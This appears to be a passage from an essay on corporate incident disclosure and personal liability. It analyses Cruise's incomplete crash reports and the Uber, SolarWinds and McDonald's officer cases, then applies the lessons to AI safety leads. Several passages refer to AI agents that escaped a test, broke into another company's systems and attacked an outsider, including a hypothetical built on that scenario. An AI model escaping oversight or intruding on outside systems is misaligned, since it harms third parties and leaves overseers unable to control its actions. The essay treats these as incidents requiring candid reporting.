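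Congress took a different approach to cyberattacks in a 2022 law that will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The government may not bring an enforcement action using information it obtained solely from such a report. People suing the company may not use the report or its drafts as evidence, but they can still obtain the logs and emails behind it. A company that fails to report loses much of this protection, since officials can then subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators. The government has been slow to write the detailed rules, so nobody knows yet how well the law works.

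Opponents object that immunity protects the negligent, and that victims could lose their remedy because a manager reported promptly. Companies might also put their most damaging facts into a protected report to keep them out of court. The 2022 law guards against this by protecting the report but not the original records. Under such a rule, a court could still obtain the on-call notes of 27 June, even if OpenAI had copied every word into its report.

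Even that limited protection has drawbacks. If OpenAI had disclosed its 80 incidents only in a protected report, Bonta could not have based a lawsuit on that number, and the public might never have learned it. Officials could partly offset this by publishing the number and types of incidents each company reported.

The aviation model also fits corporations less well than pilots. A pilot who admits a mistake risks a career and usually has no way to profit from breaking the rule, but an AI company may save a lot of money by running a test without proper monitoring. This is a good reason to give employees stronger protection than the company. An on-call engineer who reports an honest mistake the same night should keep the job and face no personal penalty, unless the engineer was reckless or lied. When a judge sets the fine, the company should get credit for reporting promptly, but it should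 still have to answer for how it ran the test.

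## Cruise and its incomplete account to regulators

In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Its operator, Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), told officials about the crash within hours, but its staff left out the dragging. Because of that omission, Cruise lost its permits and later faced a criminal charge.

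Outsiders know far more about the decisions inside Cruise than about those inside OpenAI. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report, which had been marked as privileged. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators.

### What Cruise knew by morning

The crash happened at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October. The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and fled. The first news stories left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise's car. Cruise's leaders became preoccupied with correcting the story, and one vice-president wrote to another executive, "We are drowning". They had a 14-second video that proved the stories wrong, but it ended before Cruise's car moved again.

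A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone else at Cruise understood this that night. More than a week passed before Cruise questioned the remote operators who had been connected to the car. Fortune (2024) reports that it was never determined what the operators saw.

At 3:45 a.m., the director of systems integrity, an engineer, posted in a 77-member company chat channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. The full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

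More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where participants discussed the dragging, and the chief operating officer messaged six other leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. At 6:45, senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement and decided not to. One participant recalled a fear that editing it would damage Cruise's credibility. The press team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after Cruise chose not to answer its reporter's questions.

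### One video, five audiences

Cruise answered to several authorities. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the safety of driverless vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) the safety of their passengers (CPUC, 2024). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal road-safety regulator. On 3 October, Cruise briefed all three agencies and city officials.

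| Time | Audience | What Cruise showed or said | What the audience learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | The mayor's adviser noticed the car move again, according to Cruise, but did not ask about dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, and that the presenter paused and never resumed | NHTSA saw the dragging only in the copy Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. |
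| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed: most Cruise staff remembered the full video, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | The DMV heard of the second movement from another agency and got the full video on 13 October |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | An account without the dragging; Cruise says it also offered the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | The CPUC got the full video on 19 October |
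| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without problems | Officials noticed the movement and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it |

No one from Cruise raised the dragging first in any of these conversations. The CPUC's analyst swore in a declaration that Cruise's representative had told her the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance (CPUC, 2023).

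Cruise staff knew before they met NHTSA that the car's movement was an important issue. Notes from the preparatory meeting record the deputy general counsel's view of it as "Biggest issue candidly". The team had prepared a reasonable answer, that Cruise was investigating why the car had moved and had only preliminary findings, but they planned to give it only if somebody asked. Afterwards, they marked the question "[Not discussed]" in their talking points.

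One exchange in the NHTSA conversation may have made things worse. Someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Those present disagreed about who said it first, and it was probably about the rescue, when the car had already parked. Nobody from Cruise added that the car had earlier moved with the pedestrian underneath.

Cruise usually played a video of an incident and then took questions. Staff told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". This was somewhat reasonable, because footage is harder to dismiss as spin than a company's summary, and early summaries are often wrong. The team chose the full version of the video for NHTSA so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball".

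However, the plan depended on a good internet connection and on viewers watching to the end and knowing what to ask. Some DMV officials reportedly had their heads in their hands. Even Cruise's chief legal officer said he had watched the officials instead of the screen and had left the DMV meeting unaware of the dragging. When the video finally played properly, at 3:30 p.m., two of Cruise's four representatives saw it for the first time. One described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning".

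### What the written reports left out

Cruise had to send NHTSA a written report within a day and an update after ten days. On the form, NHTSA asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to its *Consent Order*.

A paralegal drafted the first report and later said he had not known about the dragging. He sent it to two lawyers and the communications director for approval. The draft had small changes, for example from "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

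Before the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise's procedure did not require a lawyer to check the report.

Cruise described the dragging in a recall notice to NHTSA on 2 November. It added the dragging to its crash reports only the next day, in an update that GM had pressed for. Some staff had believed that the form asked only about the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, and the words "post-crash" in the form make the staff's reading hard to defend.

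### Penalties, departures and the end of the service

| Authority | Action | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended the permits for driverless service and driverless testing | 24 October 2023 | None |
| CPUC | Suspended the passenger permit, then settled over withheld information and misleading statements | October 2023; settlement accepted 20 June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order over the two incomplete reports | Announced 30 September 2024 | $1.5 million |
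| Justice Department | Criminal charge of providing a false record, with prosecution deferred for three years | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The DMV's suspension still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The CPUC soon suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public as well, KQED reported. It later imposed the maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000 (IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*). A judge accepted the settlement on 20 June (CPUC, 2024).

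The Justice Department's agreement lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports. In explaining the agreement, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California credits Cruise with publishing its internal findings and no longer employing the people it had identified as responsible (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). GM had disclosed in January 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was also investigating (Fortune, 2024).

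The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which mattered much less than losing the right to operate. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024). Vogt quit after the suspension (The Drive, *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*). Cruise fired nine executives over the crash (Lincoln Daily News, *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*) and announced in December 2023 that it was cutting 24% of its workforce.

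Cruise later resumed testing in Arizona (Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), but its driverless taxi service never returned. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. Cruise's omission in its account to regulators was therefore not the only cause of the service's end, though a year off the road probably made it harder for Cruise to compete.

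### Why the omission did further damage

Cruise had a reasonable defence for the first impact, because the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. But the Cruise car did the dragging unaided. Cruise explained the impact to regulators and left out the dragging, so every fact in its account favoured the company.

Because of the omission, regulators also could not review a safety decision they had the power to overrule. On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. Their decision may have been reasonable, but the DMV could not question it without knowing what the car had done. The driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks.

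The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds for suspending Cruise's permit: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV might therefore have suspended the permit even if Cruise had been candid, but candour would at least have given Cruise a chance to argue for a smaller response. The DMV's director had been due at Cruise's offices the day after the crash to discuss expanding the fleet. Two weeks later, a Highway Patrol official told Cruise that officials felt they had been "punked".

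Cruise's other reports then came into question too. The company reviewed everything it had filed under NHTSA's crash-reporting order and added missing details to four reports on minor crashes.

### Intent, competence and leadership

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and played it for city officials on the same day, which would have made little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

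This is good evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging, but it does not excuse the later silence. Staff knew that the video had failed in the NHTSA meeting, and some knew that the DMV had not asked about the dragging. According to second-hand accounts, one employee said after the DMV meeting that they had "dodged a bullet". Nobody called the DMV to make sure it understood that the dragging had happened.

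The firm was harsher about competence. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and wrote that "there was no captain of the ship". Different people attended different meetings, some without knowing the main facts. Leaders disbanded the crisis team less than a day after the crash.

The engineer who worked out at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved promptly warned his colleagues, and so did the first part of a safety lead's job well. He also presented the video in all four meetings where Cruise showed it. Quinn Emanuel put the main responsibility for disclosure on senior lawyers and government affairs staff. This seems right, since they ran the meetings and were trained to do this, but anyone in the room who knew the car had moved could have said so. The firm recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with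 a regulatory lawyer, approve every accident report.

The authorities applied different tests of intent. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by leaving out an essential fact, even without meaning to mislead. The criminal charge, for which Cruise accepted responsibility, included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation.

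That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. The firm worked for Cruise and had warned that further evidence might change its conclusions. On the other hand, companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial, and no jury tested this one. The charge also concerned the written report, which a bad connection could not excuse. At least one of the people who had to approve that report already knew about the dragging.

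### Making information available and telling someone

NHTSA had the full video before it received Cruise's first written report. But nobody at Cruise had told the agency that the car dragged the pedestrian, and the report omitted this required detail. The regulator did not consider the video sufficient disclosure, and Cruise was still fined and criminally charged.

Cruise could have disclosed this to officials in one sentence: "After stopping, our car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath it." It could have said this without knowing why the car had moved, and then played the video as evidence. Even if the connection failed, the officials would have known the most important fact and could have asked for the footage.

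Technical language can hide a fact. Two Cruise employees recalled telling the DMV that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", the official term for a safe, controlled stop. In its written answer to the CPUC on 19 October, Cruise said that the car had tried to reach this condition by pulling out of its lane. Cruise did not say that a person was under the car, although it attached the video.

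An AI company could make the same mistake by handing over thousands of pages of logs. If staff know that a model attacked an outsider, or that someone dismissed an earlier alarm, they should say so at the start of the report. They should also check that officials have understood, and correct the report when they learn more. Early statements can be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its break-ins was, but a company can report what happened and admit that it does not yet know why.

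AI companies may find this habit hard to learn. In a commentary on Quinn Emanuel's report, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that the conduct the report condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large companies. That does little to excuse Cruise, but it suggests that its staff followed their industry's customs in a business with stricter rules.

The comparison is limited because Cruise dealt with established regulators, a mandatory form that asked what happened after the crash, and permits that the state could suspend the same day. California's SB 53 asks only for a short statement about a much narrower class of incident, and frontier developers need no such permit. It is therefore less clear that an AI company would break a reporting law by leaving out a comparable fact, although a misleading statement could still break one.

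The facts were also simpler in Cruise's case. Its engineers established what the car had done within hours, while OpenAI needed weeks to reconstruct its agents' actions. Anyone who watched the whole video could see the car move again, but few officials could find the equivalent moment in the records of hundreds of AI agents.

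## Personal liability at Uber, SolarWinds and McDonald's

The penalties for Cruise's incomplete account to regulators fell on the company. Individual officers can also face legal action in the United States, as three cases from outside AI show. A jury convicted Uber's security chief of hiding a data breach from a federal inquiry. A regulator sued the security chief of SolarWinds, a software company, over a public statement, then dropped the case. A Delaware judge ruled that the head of human resources at McDonald's had a duty to act on warnings in his own area. No court in these cases punished an officer simply for failing to prevent the original harm.

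### Uber: a breach during an inquiry

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, became Uber's chief security officer in April 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker took personal data on about 50,000 people. The hacker had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub. In May 2015 the FTC ordered Uber to disclose any other unauthorised access to personal data, and Sullivan supervised the answers. On 4 November 2016 he testified under oath about Uber's security, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*).

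Ten days later, hackers emailed Sullivan to say they had stolen Uber's data. They had found similar keys in the company's private code and downloaded records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 licence numbers. Sullivan's team soon confirmed the theft. Someone commented in the team's incident log that "Joe was just deposed on this specific topic".

Sullivan told a subordinate, "This can't get out." Uber had a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws, and Sullivan asked Craig Clark, a lawyer on his team, how to handle the theft through it. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, ten times the programme's usual maximum, and had them sign a secrecy agreement stating that they had not taken any data. Clark testified that he told Sullivan this was inaccurate, and that Sullivan replied that the wording would stay.

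Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. After Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC then withdrew from its provisional settlement with Uber and prepared a stricter one. The court rulings in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) set out this evidence.

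Prosecutors charged Sullivan over the cover-up, not the breach itself. They could have criticized his security work, since he had run security for about 18 months and the hackers used much the same weakness as in 2014, but poor security is not obstruction. If Sullivan had told the FTC about the breach in November 2016, he would have embarrassed himself and Uber might have faced a harsher settlement, but there would have been no cover-up to prosecute.

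### The two offences and the appeal

In October 2022 the jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal agency's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about someone else's serious crime and hiding it.

To convict Sullivan of obstruction, prosecutors had to prove that a proceeding was pending, that he knew about it, and that he "corruptly" tried to impede it. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the legal definition includes withholding information as well as lying. The attempt does not have to succeed, and obstruction does not have to be the person's main aim.

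To convict Sullivan of misprision, prosecutors had to prove that the hackers had committed a federal felony, that he knew this, that he did not tell the authorities, and that he took an active step to conceal the crime. Silence alone would not have been enough, but the payment and the secrecy agreement met the requirement for an active step.

The offences carried maximum sentences of five and three years in prison, and prosecutors asked for 15 months. In May 2023 Judge William Orrick instead gave Sullivan three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. He called the case an unusual one-off and warned that the next such defendant would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis" (Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023)). In November 2024 Orrick refused to end the probation early, citing the need to deter others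 (Bloomberg Law's *Convicted Uber Security Chief Denied Early Probation Release* (2024)).

A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November (*USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown, 2025). Sullivan had argued that the secrecy agreement turned the hackers into authorised researchers, so there was no felony to hide. The court answered that a company cannot authorise a break-in after it has happened.

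He also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether his conviction required one, because Uber had a duty to disclose and the court was certain the jury had found that Sullivan wilfully caused Uber to break it. This part of the ruling matters most for safety leads. AI reporting laws mostly bind the company, but that won't protect an employee who deliberately makes the company withhold information it owes to a federal inquiry. Sullivan had told Kalanick, but that did not help him either.

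The last dispute was whether the judge should have told the jury to look for a specific link between Sullivan's conduct and the FTC's inquiry. The appeals court thought the ordinary instructions already implied that a link was required. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan said that two other federal appeals courts require judges to tell juries about the link. The Justice Department agreed that the law requires a link but opposed Supreme Court review, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026)).

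### SolarWinds: a specific promise on a website

In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its network software, which many companies and government agencies used. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of fraud for describing the company's security as much better than they knew it to be. It sought fines and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company.

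On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in a ruling that Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* summarises. He had not heard evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation.

| What the SEC objected to | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
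| The "Security Statement" on the company's website | Allowed to continue | It made specific claims that internal records allegedly contradicted |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts about security | Dismissed | They were too general for investors to rely on |
| Warnings to investors about the risk of attack | Dismissed | They described the danger plainly enough |
| The first announcements of the attack | Dismissed | They were fair, given what the company knew at the time |
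| Weak "internal accounting controls" | Dismissed | The law on these covers financial accounting, not computer security |
| Weak procedures for escalating and disclosing incidents | Dismissed | The company had a system, and misjudging some incidents did not prove it defective |

Prager and Sarlitto (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, stressed that the ruling limits the SEC's power to bring accounting-control charges after a cyberattack. The last row may matter more to AI companies. OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an alert on 27 June 2026. By Engelmayer's reasoning, such an error alone does not show that a company lacked a proper system.

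The SEC's claim about the Security Statement survived because the statement was specific. SolarWinds told readers that it enforced strong passwords and limited each employee's access to what the job required. The SEC alleged that Brown approved and promoted the statement while he and his colleagues were recording serious failures in both areas. If the allegation is true, the statement was false whether or not anyone attacked the company.

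SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, but Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* explains that securities law applied because the statement stayed online, where investors could read it, after the company sold shares to the public. An AI company that lists its shares may have the same problem with old safety pages. Anthropic, for example, has published many specific commitments and descriptions of its safeguards. Someone, most obviously the safety lead, should check each of them against current practice.

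In July 2025 both sides told the court they had agreed to a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency attributed this to "the exercise of its discretion" and added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing contains no explanation of what had changed since July. No court decided whether the statement was false or whether Brown knew it was. The SEC cannot sue him again over the same conduct, but it could bring a similar case against someone else.

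### McDonald's: what an officer owes the company

The cases against Sullivan and Brown concerned what they told outsiders or withheld from them, while the McDonald's case concerned an officer's duty to the company.

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's worldwide from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. They filed a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to McDonald's rather than to the affected employees.

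In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim against Fairhurst to proceed. Delaware's courts have unusual influence because many large American companies, including OpenAI's main business and Anthropic, are incorporated there. Directors of Delaware companies have had a duty of oversight since the 1996 *Caremark* decision. According to Goodwin (2023), Laster's decision was the first in Delaware to hold expressly that officers also have this duty.

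The two duties differ mainly in scope. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for the whole company, and must respond when it produces signs of wrongdoing, or "red flags". An officer's duty normally covers only the officer's own area. The head of human resources, for example, needs a way of learning about harassment but not about accounting fraud, although they may still have to report a sufficiently glaring problem elsewhere. Officers must also report red flags upward. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery tied this requirement to the board's dependence on day-to-day managers for timely information.

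A breach of either duty is hard to prove, because the plaintiff must show bad faith. An officer acts in bad faith by knowing about red flags and consciously ignoring them, or by knowingly making no effort to gather information. Even serious carelessness is not enough, although it may support a separate claim for gross negligence. The plaintiffs also accused Fairhurst of harassing employees himself. Laster thought this made it easier to infer that Fairhurst had deliberately ignored harassment by others, but few safety leads will have such an obvious motive to ignore red flags.

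On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had known about the problem but had taken steps to deal with it. The same day, he dismissed the entire suit, including the claim against Fairhurst. A claim against an officer belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue, and the shareholders had not shown that this board was unfit to decide. No court ever decided whether Fairhurst acted in bad faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) suggests the dismissal raises questions about how much weight the January ruling carries.

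The board's control over such lawsuits probably protects safety leads better than the bad-faith standard does, because directors will hesitate to sue someone whose emails may show that the board ignored the same warning.

### One safety lead, four versions

Suppose the head of safety at a Delaware AI company receives a warning that agents have escaped from a test. The agents then break into another company's systems, and the FTC opens an inquiry. The table applies the three legal tests to four ways the head of safety might respond.

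| The safety lead... | Obstruction or concealment (Uber) | Fraudulent public statement (SolarWinds) | Bad-faith oversight (McDonald's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses the warning | No | No | No |
| reports it, but the chief executive lets the test continue | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| approves a public claim that staff watch every test live, knowing it is false | Probably not, unless the aim is to mislead the FTC | Quite possibly | Possibly |
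| deletes messages about the warning after learning of the inquiry | Very likely | No | Very likely |

A lead who misses the warning may deserve to lose the job, but an honest mistake does not make the lead personally liable under any of the three tests. That changes if a message shows that the lead understood the danger and chose to ignore it. It could also change if the lead knew for months that nobody was reading the alerts, because that is close to having no reporting system.

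A lead who reports the warning and is overruled has done what the McDonald's ruling requires. The lead is less protected if they know that the chief executive is hiding the matter from the board, and should then tell a director. Telling the boss satisfies a duty to the company, but Sullivan's case shows that it does not entitle anyone to help the company deceive an agency afterwards. If the agency has asked for the warning, an overruled lead should therefore refuse to approve an account that omits it. The appeals court left open whether someone with no personal duty to speak can obstruct an inquiry purely by staying silent.

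Liability for the public claim depends mostly on its wording and on what the lead knew. "We take safety very seriously" is probably too vague for a fraud case, but "staff watch every test live" is either true or false. The claim must also matter to investors. A lead who checked the claim and had good reason to believe it has a strong defence even if it turns out to be wrong. California can enforce SB 53's ban on false statements only against the developer, so the state might fine the company while the SEC pursued the lead over the same sentence. If the sentence appeared in a reply to the FTC instead of on a website, the case would be much more like Sullivan's.

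Deleting the messages is the clearest case, and it would not help the lead if the FTC later found copies elsewhere. The lead would have a defence if an automatic system had deleted them before anyone had a duty to preserve records. Openly withholding a document on a lawyer's advice that it is privileged is also different, because the agency can ask a judge to rule on it. But a lawyer's approval gives little protection to someone who knows the stated facts are false. Clark had advised that Uber could treat the theft as a bug bounty if certain conditions were met, and the jury still convicted Sullivan.

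The obstruction law used against Sullivan covers obstruction of federal agencies and Congress, so a safety lead who hid records from California's attorney general would face state law instead. A separate federal law on destroying or falsifying records carries up to 20 years in prison. It also covers people who act "in contemplation of" a federal investigation, so a lead who deletes evidence before any official letter arrives could still be prosecuted.

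Much of this is untested for AI. Misprision requires someone to have committed a felony, and if no person intended a model to break into a system, there may be no felony for a safety lead to conceal. Prosecutors would then have to rely on obstruction. A safety lead also may not count as an officer, because some heads of safety are several levels below the chief executive, whereas Fairhurst was an executive vice-president.

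Delaware judges may also hesitate to treat an escaped model as a red flag. Oversight claims usually succeed only when an officer or director ignored signs of lawbreaking, not ordinary business risk. In 2022, another Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder suit against SolarWinds' directors over the same cyberattack, partly because the plaintiffs had not tied the poor security to a violation of law. SB 53 may weaken that defence for AI companies, because a large developer that breaches its own safety framework now breaks the law.

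### Candour and fear

The argument for personal liability starts from the fact that large companies can pay fines out of revenue, whereas an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. Prosecutors sought prison for Sullivan, arguing that token punishments for executives "undermine respect for the law" (quoted in KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach*). Sullivan told the court that he should have fought for transparency and had done so in every situation since. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because he was hoping for a light sentence.

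Personal liability can also strengthen an honest employee's position. A safety lead who objects to a misleading answer on principle may seem difficult, but is harder to overrule if they can also say that signing it could send them to prison.

Many security chiefs saw the case differently. Orrick received 186 letters before sentencing. At least one was signed by more than 50 security chiefs, and letters warned of a chilling effect across the profession, according to The Record's *Former Uber CSO avoids prison, sentenced to three-year probation*. Some security chiefs wrote that they now feared jail. Orrick replied that he was "not sure that they understand what the facts are", which seems fair, since most security chiefs will never pay off hackers or put a false statement in a contract.

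The letters are good evidence that people were afraid, but they don't show that anyone left the profession or refused a job. Sullivan's career suggests that employers were not easily deterred either. Cloudflare, an internet company, made him its security chief in 2018, the year after Uber fired him and disclosed the breach.

His supporters argued more persuasively that Kalanick and Clark both knew about the breach and had left Sullivan to take the blame. Jurors rejected this as a defence (Insurance Journal's *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup* (2023)), and rightly, because one person's guilt does not excuse another's. But Orrick himself wondered why prosecutors had not charged Kalanick (Atkins's *Ex-Uber Exec Gets Probation For Obstructing 2016 Hack* (2023)). Nobody has proved that Kalanick committed a crime. Still, if prosecutors usually stop at the security chief,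 a chief executive may conclude that it is safest to let a subordinate handle the secrets, and capable people will have good reason to refuse the subordinate's job.

Liability can even make companies less candid. In the SolarWinds case, the court dismissed claims over vague praise of the company's security but let the claim over the one detailed description proceed. A cautious lawyer would conclude that an AI company should publish less detail about its safeguards, and SB 53 gives it plenty of discretion to do so.

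Whether liability does more good than harm depends on what it punishes. An honest safety lead can easily avoid an obstruction charge by telling the truth when an agency asks and leaving the records alone. But anyone can misjudge an alarm, and if the law punished that, sensible people would turn the job down. Sullivan's conviction for obstruction is justified by this standard. Brown's case is more troubling, because he spent two years as a defendant and the case ended without a finding either way.

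Companies can remove some of their safety leads' fear of personal liability without protecting dishonesty. They can extend their directors' insurance to safety leads, pay for a separate lawyer when a lead needs one, and give leads the right to correct safety claims before publication. This insurance does not usually cover deliberate crimes, so it would help someone in Brown's position much more than someone in Sullivan's.
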